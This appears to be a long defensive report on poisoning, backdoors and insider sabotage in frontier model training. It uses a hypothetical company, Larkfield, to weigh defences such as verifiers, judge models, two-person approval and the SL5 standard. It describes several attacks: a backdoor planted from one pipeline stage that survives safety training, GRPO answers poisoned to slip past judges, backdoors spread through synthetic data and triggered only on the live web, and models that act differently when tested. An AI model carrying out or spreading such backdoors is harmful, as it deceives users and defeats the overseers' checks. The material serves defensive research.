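Decentralised data parallelism has a well-studied defence against participants who send false updates. Called *robust aggregation*, it replaces the plain average of the updates with something less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five participants each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest ones propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker proposes 100. The average is 20.8, so the attacker controls the update if the system uses the average. The median, or middle value, is still 1.0.

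These methods work because honest participants start each round from the same weights and usually train on similar data, so their updates should be similar. An update that is far from the rest is suspicious even if nobody knows the correct value.

An attacker can avoid suspicion by staying within the honest range. If three honest participants propose 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, two attackers who propose 1.1 move the median from 1.0 to 1.1. The shift is small, but the attackers can repeat it at every step, always in the direction they want. Once they outnumber the honest participants, they can set the median themselves. In an open network, one person may be able to do this by joining under many names.

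Robust aggregation can also discard useful updates from honest participants with unusual data. If only one participant has documents in a rare language, its updates may look like an attack, and the model won't learn the language.

Larkfield could use the same comparison if it split its cluster into four sites. It would know that no site was using a false identity, and the comparison would reveal faulty chips as well as tampering.

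### A backdoor planted from one part of a model

In pipeline parallelism, participants hold different layers of the model, so they have no matching updates to compare. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues tested how much harm a single participant could do in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026). They split a one-billion-parameter Llama model into four equal parts and gave the attacker the second. During training, the attacker could change only that part and could see neither the model's input text nor its answers. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

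Before the shared run, the attacker used the public model that everyone started from to prepare a change to its own part of the model. The change made the whole model comply with dangerous requests that contained a trigger word. The attacker introduced the change gradually during the run.

The finished model answered 94% of unsafe requests when the trigger was present. A model fine-tuned without the attack answered about 20%, which Ersoy and colleagues think may be a side effect of the fine-tuning, so the backdoor accounts for most of the 94%. The model learned the financial material almost as well as it would have without the attack, so a team that watched only the loss would have had little reason to suspect anything.

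Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on about 60% of unsafe requests. This training used the same collection of harmful requests as the attack, which should have favoured the defender, although a real defender wouldn't know the trigger. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the loss jumped and later safety training removed the backdoor. Monitoring the loss for jumps is therefore still useful, because it forces an attacker to work slowly, which leaves more time for other checks.

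The experiment shows that a participant doesn't need the whole model to plant a backdoor, but it tested only one small model. In a frontier model divided into dozens of parts, each participant would hold a much smaller share, which might not be enough. The attacker also needed a copy of the starting model and had to know which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues argue that having a copy is normal in decentralised training, and that an attacker who didn't know its layers in advance could prepare a change for every possible part.

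Larkfield's own staff control every part of its model, so an outsider could not carry out this attack. But an engineer with access to only the machines that hold certain layers would be in a similar position to the attacker. Limiting each engineer to one part of the model might therefore protect it less than it appears to.

### Checking the traffic between parts

Ersoy and colleagues left defences to future work. The closest existing defence comes from Pluralis Research, another decentralised-training start-up. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted machines called verifiers between the parts of the model. Several workers hold copies of each part, and every activation and gradient passes through a verifier. The verifier keeps a running average of what it receives:

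new average = *β* × old average + (1 − *β*) × mean of the latest values

Here *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the average changes. The verifier flags a worker whose values differ from this average by more than a threshold, which adjusts as training proceeds. It bans a worker after one extreme deviation or five smaller ones. A long run of normal behaviour cancels earlier violations.

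False values from an early part distort everything the later parts calculate, so honest workers on those later parts may appear to be at fault. When a verifier catches a bad value, it signals the verifiers of later parts not to flag their own workers for that batch.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested the system on models of up to 4 billion parameters and with up to 176 workers. It achieved F1 scores above 90%, which means it caught most attackers and flagged few honest workers. Across more than 75 attack setups, it caught the most damaging attacks more often and missed some weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the missed attacks do little harm because training still converges on a good solution.

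Convergence is the right test for disruption and general loss of quality, but it does little to detect backdoors, since the backdoored Llama model also learned its task well. In all the attacks Dolatabadi and colleagues describe, the attacker sends false or distorted numbers to interrupt training. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post from Gensyn, the start-up where Ersoy and Blagoev work, warns that verification based on learning may offer no security against their attack, because the attack preserves performance.

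Verification also requires the verifiers, the holders of the first and last parts, and more than half the workers on each part to be honest. Every worker must be honest for an initial period of training, so that the averages start out correct. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the attacker was the only holder of its part, so there was no honest majority. Duplicating every calculation would reduce the need for trust but take up half the computing power. Random spot checks use less, but Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks ruin training within a few steps, possibly before any check takes place.

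### When participants share only text

Reinforcement learning suits decentralised training because participants can exchange short answers instead of huge sets of numbers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a popular method called GRPO. Models write a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. The training software then calculates each answer's *advantage*:

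advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. It applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, so anything that accompanies a correct solution gets the same credit. The scoring program usually checks only the format and the final result, so an attacker can submit a correct answer with harmful text in the explanation, and the other models will learn to produce both.

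In the main experiments, four copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained together, and the attacker controlled one of them. The attack's success rate was as high as 100% within 50 rounds. The table shows what the attacker taught the three honest models and how two defences performed.

| Planted behaviour | Without a defence | Likelihood check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant phrase to maths answers | Almost 100% success within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
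| Claiming that 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Failed until about round 50, after which the models unlearned it |
| Using a code library that the attacker might control | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing needlessly long answers | More than doubled their length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, which is still very small. Blagoev and colleagues knew of no decentralised reinforcement learning system that was paying its participants. But the same weakness could matter in ordinary training, where some systems use one group of machines to write answers and another to update the model. If Larkfield rented the first group, the operator of those machines could submit poisoned answers without directly changing the weights.

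Robust aggregation does not apply to plain-text answers because they have no meaningful average or median. A developer could instead discard answers with unusual scores, but a poisoned answer that is otherwise correct gets the same score as an unpoisoned correct one.

Discarding unusual scores would also interfere with learning. Suppose one of the twelve answers in a group is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The correct answer has an advantage of about 3.3, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.3. A filter that removed the outlier would leave eleven identical scores, so the model would learn nothing from the question. Early in training, a rare correct answer may be the most useful example available.

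**Who chooses the questions** has a large effect on the attacker's chances. When all participants answer the same questions, the attacker supplies only some of the answers in each group, and its attack fails if it has a very small share of the network. When participants choose their own questions and write whole groups of answers, the attack that taught false sums worked almost as well with a much smaller share. Assigning everyone the same questions offers some protection even before anyone inspects an answer. Hiding the correct answers from participants doesn't provide this protection, because an attacker can usually work them out.

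In the likelihood check, each participant runs the answers it receives through its own copy of the model and rejects an answer if any token falls outside the model's 50 most likely next tokens. The check takes little compute, and it caught the irrelevant phrase and the suspicious library. It missed the false sum because a small model ranks "5" high enough as a continuation of "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, which came from the trained model.

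The check requires all participants to have the same model. If they also published their random seeds and their calculations were exactly repeatable, others could regenerate each answer and reject any that differed. Blagoev and colleagues think this could be a perfect defence but did not build it. It would face the same rounding problem that makes it hard to repeat part of a training run exactly.

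The second defence uses another model, with 14 billion parameters, as a judge. If the judge classifies an answer as malicious, the answer's score becomes zero. In a separate test, the judge accepted 86% of answers with the irrelevant phrase when it gave only a verdict, but 3.75% when it had to explain its reasoning first. Requiring an explanation also reduced the share of good answers it accepted from 95% to about 75%. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the good answers, but also 37% of those with the phrase.

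Neither defence stopped the long answers, because a long, correct answer may be honest. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. They did not test attackers who knew about the defences. Such an attacker might write an answer that persuades the judge to approve it.

### Live web access or an offline copy

A pre-training corpus is normally fixed before the run starts, but an agent learning to use a web browser may read live pages during training. The owners of those pages can change them after the developer has checked them, and could also show the agent content that human visitors never see. Live access makes auditing harder because nobody can exactly repeat that part of the training if the pages have changed.

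In October 2026 OpenAI chose to train its frontier models without internet access, a change it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its agents now use an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network barriers that cut the entire cluster off from the internet.

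OpenAI made this choice mainly to protect other people's systems from its models, so it is not evidence that the company fears sabotage. But the barrier also protects the models, since an outsider can no longer place instructions on a live page for an agent in training to read. Google has built a sealed imitation of the internet for training and testing its agents, and Infobae's *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) reports that this imitation also protects the agents from malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

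If a malicious page gets into the offline copy, agents may keep encountering it in every run. However, Larkfield could search the copy, fingerprint it and remove the page once for all later runs. It would have to protect the copy carefully, because anyone who could edit it would influence everything the agents saw. The main route of attack would shift from outsiders to insiders, which helps only if the company controls its insiders better than it controls web content.

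Closed environments are also expensive. OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Complete physical separation would cost even more. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would require having research teams at data centres around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify this.

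Even a closed cluster may need some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI reduced its connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Larkfield would need similar information to notice sabotage. It could send its logs through hardware that physically lets data out but not in, though engineers would then need a separate way to send in commands and software updates.

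An artificial environment also has to be convincing. Infobae explains that an agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, for example because the buttons on a website don't work. Training an agent in a crude imitation of the web could therefore teach it habits that don't carry over to the real web, and testing it in the imitation could miss bad behaviour. An attacker might exploit the differences between the two by planting a backdoor that activates only on the live internet.

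### Poison passed on through model-generated data

Three AI subagents build Google's artificial websites. One specifies what each site should do, another writes the code, and the third checks for programming errors, layout problems and poor accessibility. As Infobae describes them, these checks don't cover poisoning. If someone poisoned the model that writes the code, it could put harmful material into many sites at once, and agents trained on those sites might learn from it.

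This risk arises whenever a developer uses one model to write training data for another. The amount of poison passed on is roughly:

poisoned examples = examples generated × share that contain the behaviour × share the filter misses

Suppose a poisoned Larkfield model writes 500 million training examples, one in a million contains the planted behaviour, and the filter misses half of those. The next model would train on 250 poisoned examples, the same number that planted a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used documents designed to teach a particular response, so accidental copies might work less well. Even so, a model that writes a very large amount of data could pass the behaviour on while showing it too rarely for testers to notice.

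A backdoor with a rare trigger may die out in this way, because if the trigger never appears while the poisoned model is writing data, the behaviour won't appear in the data either. A backdoor with a common trigger is more likely to survive. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for example, responded to an ordinary type of file path, which could easily turn up in requests for synthetic code. A secretly loyal model, if capable enough, might deliberately write examples that pass on its loyalty.

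In the text-sharing experiment, poison passed between models on a small scale. Honest models learned the planted behaviour, and because every participant shared its answers, later rounds included poisoned answers from honest participants. Within 20 rounds, more than 60% of honest models' answers could carry the behaviour. However, the training method rewarded the poisoned answers for being correct, so ordinary training on generated text might spread the behaviour more slowly.

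Blagoev and colleagues also tried using the models in training to judge the answers they received, but this worked poorly. Larkfield should therefore be wary of letting a model check its own synthetic data, because whatever poisoned the model's writing may also have affected its checking. A judge from another developer would be more independent, though Larkfield would have to trust that company too.

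Larkfield can restart training from a fixed corpus without model-generated text if it discovers that an earlier model was poisoned. Larkfield's provenance records would also have to show which later models had learned from the poisoned one, directly or through another model. But a fixed corpus becomes outdated and can't replace the interactive exercises that agents learn from, so Larkfield would probably use both kinds of data and keep them separate.

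## How the organisation behind a training run changes the threats and the defences

Larkfield can protect a fixed corpus only if it controls everyone who can change it, and that control depends partly on who employs them. A technician who replaces chips at Larkfield's own site works for Larkfield. If Larkfield rented the site from a cloud provider, the technician would have the same access, but Larkfield couldn't vet or dismiss him.

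Every partner that receives access adds possible internal attackers. Some partners also bring defences that a company can't get by itself, such as government background checks.

### From one company to several states

A single company has the fewest kinds of insider, mainly its own staff and AI agents. Its managers can change the access rules in a day and dismiss anyone who breaks them. But they can't check job applicants against intelligence files, and few people inside the company can stop a chief executive from overriding a rule. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. These cases show that executives sometimes deceive outsiders on a large scale, though none involved tampering with an AI model.

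A company that rents its chips and buys much of its data also depends on people whom other firms hire and supervise. The computing provider may have a motive for sabotage if it sells a competing model or if its home government pressures it. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, warn states that a foreign computing provider could manipulate a model's behaviour, plant weaknesses in it or cut off access during a political dispute. A private customer faces the same risks.

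Larkfield could write security requirements into its contracts, but a large cloud provider might refuse to let a smaller customer vet its technicians. Larkfield would then need chips that protect the model from the people who run the machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) says that such chips should, among other things, run only signed code and block the host computer from reading their memory. Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the host's processor for some of these functions, and manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which matters most to a developer whose chips are in someone else's building.

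A government-led project could use security clearances, counterintelligence services and guarded sites. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might bring all development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task) into one project, without taking a position on whether it should. The paper proposes a board with legal power to block the training of new models, protected ways for staff to dissent, and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff could trigger.

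A right to pause the run would let an engineer who suspects poisoning stop it before the damage spreads. It would also give a saboteur a legitimate way to stop the run, and each day of a false alarm at Larkfield would leave $4.8 million of chip time idle. A separate team could confirm or end each pause within hours. Punishing honest false alarms would be a mistake, because staff would stop raising alarms.

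Hastings-Woodhouse says that the project's leaders should consider how to handle sabotage attempts by hostile states as the project nears its goal, and leaves the choice of defences to them. Hastings-Woodhouse also calls for plans to deal with an internal power grab, in which the attacker might be a senior official who wants the model to be loyal to them personally. Centralisation would make disruption more damaging, because a foreign state would have only one American project to disrupt. This would happen if the government took over the chips that other developers need, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the Defense Production Act might permit.

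A multinational partnership gives several governments a share in the project and therefore, in most designs, access to it. Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling the resources of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and most of the work would happen at a few core facilities. To reduce the danger from foreign providers, the partnership would minimise its use of computing that outsiders own or host, though it would still depend largely on American chips.

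Abecassis and colleagues don't discuss staff vetting or sabotage by insiders. This leaves open the politically difficult question of whether one member of such a partnership may investigate another member's citizens. A member might want to bias the model towards its own values or industries, or plan to leave and take what it has learned, but the other members can hardly exclude a founding government's staff on suspicion alone.

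Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership could move frontier training to facilities with extensive security controls, and Belfield argues that it could be more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or single states. However, concentrating training in this way makes it easier to stop, as with any single cluster.

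For training inside one country, Belfield wants governments to require companies to strengthen their protections over time, against theft and for the integrity of training. Belfield measures these protections by RAND's five security levels and suggests that companies may need help from intelligence agencies to reach the top two. But RAND designed those levels around the theft of weights, so a company might meet them and still leave its training open to poisoning.

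The table compares the four forms of organisation. Its entries on motives and politics are judgements. The government-led project and the partnership exist only as proposals.

| Organisation | Who has inside access | Possible motives | Controls within reach | Controls that are hard to impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | Staff, executives, AI agents | Grievance, bribery, foreign recruitment, personal power | Quick rule changes; dismissal | Government background checks; limits on executives |
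| Company reliant on contractors and cloud providers | The same, plus providers' technicians and data workers | The same, plus commercial rivalry and pressure from a provider's government | Contracts; tests of delivered data; protective chips | Vetting or monitoring a provider's staff |
| Government-led project | Cleared staff, officials, contractors | Espionage; a politician's wish for a loyal model | Clearances; counterintelligence; guarded sites | Hiring many foreign researchers; restraining political leaders |
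| Multinational partnership | Staff and sites from every member | National advantage; influence over the model's values | Approval by several governments; independent audits | Vetting another member's citizens; inspecting its private data |

Strict nationality rules would make it harder for a government-led project to recruit leading researchers. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China.

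### Limiting what one person can do

Under a *need-to-know* rule, staff can see only what their work requires. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving different stages of data filtering to different teams, so one team might look for spam and another for hidden messages. An insider on either team would then struggle to design poisoned data that passes every stage.

Secrets are hard to contain, though, as a later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights (the know-how behind AI progress) points out. Weights can be kept in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. It is easier for Larkfield to limit who can change a filter than to limit who knows how it works.

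Requiring two people to approve a sensitive change should stop a lone insider from making it, but only if the second person is independent and looks closely. Suppose 200 engineers can approve changes to Larkfield's training code, and four of them secretly work for the same state. One of the four submits a malicious change. If the software picks the reviewer at random from the other 199 engineers, the chance of picking an accomplice is 3 in 199, or about 1.5%. If the engineer can choose the reviewer, they can pick an accomplice every time.

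Honest reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss half of all well-disguised malicious changes, then:

chance of approval = 1.5% + (98.5% × 50%) ≈ 51%

Catching the three accomplices would only reduce this to 50%, so Larkfield would gain far more from better reviews. Larkfield also shouldn't count two copies of the same AI model as two reviewers, because whatever corrupted one would probably have corrupted the other.

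The reviewers' time is fairly cheap. ByteDance interrupted training about 105 times a day to change code or data. If a second person spent 15 minutes reviewing each change, the work would occupy three or four people full-time. Waiting for a reviewer costs more, because an hour's delay in restarting Larkfield's cluster leaves $200,000 of chip time idle.

Approval rules also give people the power to block work. If *n* people can vote on a change and at least *k* of them must agree, then:

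saboteurs needed to approve a bad change = *k*

saboteurs needed to block a good change = *n* − *k* + 1

If a checkpoint needs approval from two of five voters, two saboteurs could approve a poisoned one, and it would take four to block a clean one. If all five voters had to approve, it would take five saboteurs to poison the model this way, but only one to hold up the run. Larkfield could therefore require more approvals to release a model than to restart a crashed run, since a release can usually wait a day.

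### Checking people and their work

The people who build a system shouldn't be the only ones who test it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team separate from the staff who manage the risks, as well as an internal audit team. At Larkfield, one team could maintain the data filter while another secretly planted known bad samples to test it. An employee who weakened the filter then wouldn't be the one reporting whether it still worked. The drawbacks are that Larkfield must employ two sets of people with scarce skills, and that the testers may know too little about the filter to find its subtler faults.

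Vetting looks for signs that someone may be disloyal or open to pressure. In the scheme that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, every job has one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the top two levels along with their referees. Staff are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.

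These checks are expensive and intrusive, and they may miss someone whose motive develops later. Vetting before hiring would probably have done little to stop the former ByteDance intern, whose alleged grievance was about the job itself. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but leave open whether it is strong enough. They also don't know how to make checks on foreign staff equivalent to those on Americans, or how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow.

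Once people are hired, Larkfield can record what they do. The chained fingerprints that protect its data records can also protect a log of who changed a file, approved a release or deleted a checkpoint. The log helps investigators after an attack and may deter anyone who expects to be identified.

Using the log to spot a saboteur in advance is much harder. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a US national laboratory's report on nuclear facilities, describes insider threats as subtle and adaptive, with little data available for study. It suggests that AI could watch continuously and find patterns that people miss. But even an accurate monitor would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 staff, two of them saboteurs, and a monitor that flags 90% of saboteurs and 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 20 innocent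 employees and 1.8 saboteurs, so only about one in twelve flagged people would be a saboteur.

Larkfield should therefore respond to a flag by reviewing the person's recent changes, which it can do discreetly, before it suspends anyone. Heavy-handed monitoring could also create the kind of grievance that leads to sabotage.

### The first draft of the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together engineers, government specialists and security staff from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version, dated March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chips and vetting programmes. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years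 and up to a billion dollars.

The standard aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Isolated areas within that network, called *Weight Enclaves*, would hold the weights and run only code that had passed testing and carried an approved digital signature.

Several of the rules would directly hinder a saboteur:

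- Sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval, and at least one of them must hold the highest of the five sensitivity levels.
- Two authorised people must be present at all times in the secure areas. Anyone below the highest level needs an escort, and the developer logs everything they do there.
- All outside data goes first to a separate holding area for automated screening, and people review at least a sample of whatever the software flags.
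- The developer records which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that it can scan old data again when detection improves.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave important gaps. They let each developer decide which actions need two approvals, with an emphasis on those that involve the weights and the secret keys that protect them. A developer might therefore comply while still allowing one person to edit a data filter. They acknowledge that current screening can't reliably catch poison from sophisticated attackers, so although the holding area ensures that someone checks the data, the check may fail.

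The draft's rules on logging are less complete than its rules on approval. It requires tamper-evident logs for the checks that chips run on their own software, but not for the everyday actions of staff. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security frameworks, which may fill this gap, but they leave a detailed comparison with the US military's requirements to a later version. They also defer defences against misaligned AI models, although they describe such models as a distinct kind of insider threat. Two-person approval and signed code would still limit such a model somewhat.

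Availability gets the least attention. The draft says developers should use several suppliers where they can, but doesn't specify how far sites should separate their power, cooling and fire protection. One security measure could make disruption easier. Each connection between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. If the devices block all traffic when they fail, a fault in either one cuts the connection. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as an open question.

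The draft also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that a thief would need an impractically long time to copy the weights. The limit does not stop poison from coming in, but it affects recovery because a developer would have to move large checkpoints between sites on encrypted drives. Sending a drive to another site each day would give Larkfield the disconnected backup it needs against an intruder who deletes everything. But a run that spans several sites has to exchange updates often, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their limit may make such training infeasible.

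It is too early to say how well the standard works in practice. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the team behind the standard is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

### What the controls cost researchers

Banerjee and Aarne recommend many of these controls but acknowledge their drawbacks. Separating the filtering teams lowers productivity, which may leave the company with worse filters. It also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. More generally, they say, lost productivity discourages companies from adopting strong security.

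Need-to-know rules concentrate power, which is especially awkward when they are meant to defend against secret loyalties. An executive who wanted to plant one would have fewer knowledgeable colleagues to deceive. The rules are safer alongside an independent board and protected channels for dissent, which give someone who notices part of the problem a way to have it investigated.

Fewer people would also be able to study the model closely. Under the SL5 draft, *interpretability* research (the study of a model's internals) on a protected model's weights must take place inside a Weight Enclave, where staff may not write and run code interactively. A researcher who now tries 20 small variations in an afternoon would have to get each new piece of code tested and signed first. If each signing took a day, the same 20 variations could take four working weeks.

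Thiergart and colleagues reply that staff can experiment freely enough outside the enclaves. The wider secure network allows rapid prototyping and code that humans have not fully reviewed, and AI models can run their own experiments there in confined environments. The task force also wants to give developers the option of SL5 rather than impose it on all research now, and it invites evidence that a requirement is unnecessary or too burdensome.

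This reply is reasonable for developing new tools, which researchers can try first on less sensitive models. It works less well for investigating a suspect model, since a backdoor in Larkfield's newest model may not exist in any other. As a compromise, Larkfield could approve a flexible set of analysis tools in advance, so that researchers inside the enclave could vary their questions without submitting new code each time. Larkfield would have to check that nobody could use the tools to alter the weights.

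The balance also depends on timing. Thiergart and colleagues are writing about a developer close to automating AI research, when a poisoned model could corrupt every later model. The full controls are harder to justify for a small experimental model that Larkfield will delete next week.

### How security decides which technical defences matter

Forethought's note on data poisoning describes three possible levels of security, which it calls Plans A, B and C. The level of security determines how much a defender can learn from auditing a model, which means testing its behaviour and examining its internals for hidden aims.

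| Plan | What the developer does | Main opening for an attacker | Technical work that could help | Suggested share of new research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Audits the trained model | Replace the model after the audit | Demonstrations of the danger | About 5% |
| B | Also stops anyone swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Train the model on poisoned data that nobody recorded | Audits that work without knowing what the data contained | About 55% |
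| A | Also keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | Hide poison in the recorded data | Filters, and audits that use the records | About 40% |

Forethought suspects that frontier companies are currently in Plan C. In this situation, better audits and filters can't solve the problem because an attacker can swap the model after the audit, so the developer needs ordinary security instead. Researchers can still build models with dangerous secret loyalties in the laboratory to try to persuade companies to protect themselves.

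Plan B guarantees that the audited model is the one in use, so better audits become worthwhile. But the auditors don't know what an attacker may have added to the training data, and a backdoor could respond to any password. Forethought suggests an experiment in which the defenders train ten passwords of their own into a model, train them out again, and test whether this also removes an eleventh password they don't know. Another idea is to train in a "master password" that overrides all the others, and include it in every conversation after release. Either method might fail against a password that works differently from the defenders' examples.

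Forethought proposes giving the defenders advantages in these experiments, such as more computing power and the right to act last. If the defenders still lose, that would be evidence that a developer needs better security as well as better audits.

Under Plan A, the defenders can filter everything that enters training and search it again when an audit finds something odd. Forethought suggests giving the attackers more and more help until they succeed, for example by letting them practise against the filter or inspect the model halfway through training. Each success would show which security measure is worth adding.

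Forethought thinks Plan A is the better long-term solution but gives Plan B slightly more research effort, because the risk is higher there and companies may not have time to build full records if AI advances very quickly. The percentages are one author's rough guess.

### Larkfield as a company and as a partnership

Suppose Larkfield is still a single company and only audits its finished models, as in Plan C. Its first priority should be to stop anyone from swapping the approved weights or prompt. It can sign both, check that the deployed versions match them, and require two employees to approve any replacement. Since the chief executive can pressure both employees, an outside auditor should hold one of the keys needed to sign a release.

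Larkfield's next priority should be complete data records. Larkfield owns the cluster and employs the data team, so it can order every team to use the same recording system. It can also require suppliers to accept that system as a condition of payment. Until the records are ready, it would help to run audits that don't rely on assumptions about the data. After that, Larkfield should spend more on filters and on tools that trace bad behaviour back to particular files.

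Suppose five governments take over Larkfield and run it as a partnership, with the chips split equally among three countries. Protection against swaps becomes politically easier, because no member wants another to replace the model in secret. Each member could hold one key, and a release could require three of the five. Two disloyal members could then neither approve a poisoned model nor block a clean one.

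Records of training data become harder to check when several organisations train a model together. Abecassis and colleagues point to a Franco-British project on federated learning, which lets computing centres train a model together while each keeps full control of its own data. This might persuade a health ministry to contribute medical records, but it also prevents the other members from searching them for poison. A member could share fingerprints of its files without revealing their contents, but the fingerprints wouldn't show whether the files were already poisoned.

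The partnership would therefore probably remain at Plan B for longer than the company, and should put more effort into audits that don't need the training data. Its advantage here is that each member could run its own audit and keep its methods secret from the others, so a saboteur from one country couldn't prepare the model for every test. But each auditing team would need access to the weights, which increases the risk of theft.

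The partnership also has to plan for a member leaving. If the country hosting a third of the chips withdrew on day 45 of the 90-day run, the remaining sites would need about 67 days to finish the work instead of 45, even if they lost no data. If that country held the only recent checkpoints, the remaining members might have to start again. Every host should keep a tested copy of the checkpoints, training code and data records, and the members should agree before the run begins on who will supply replacement chips.
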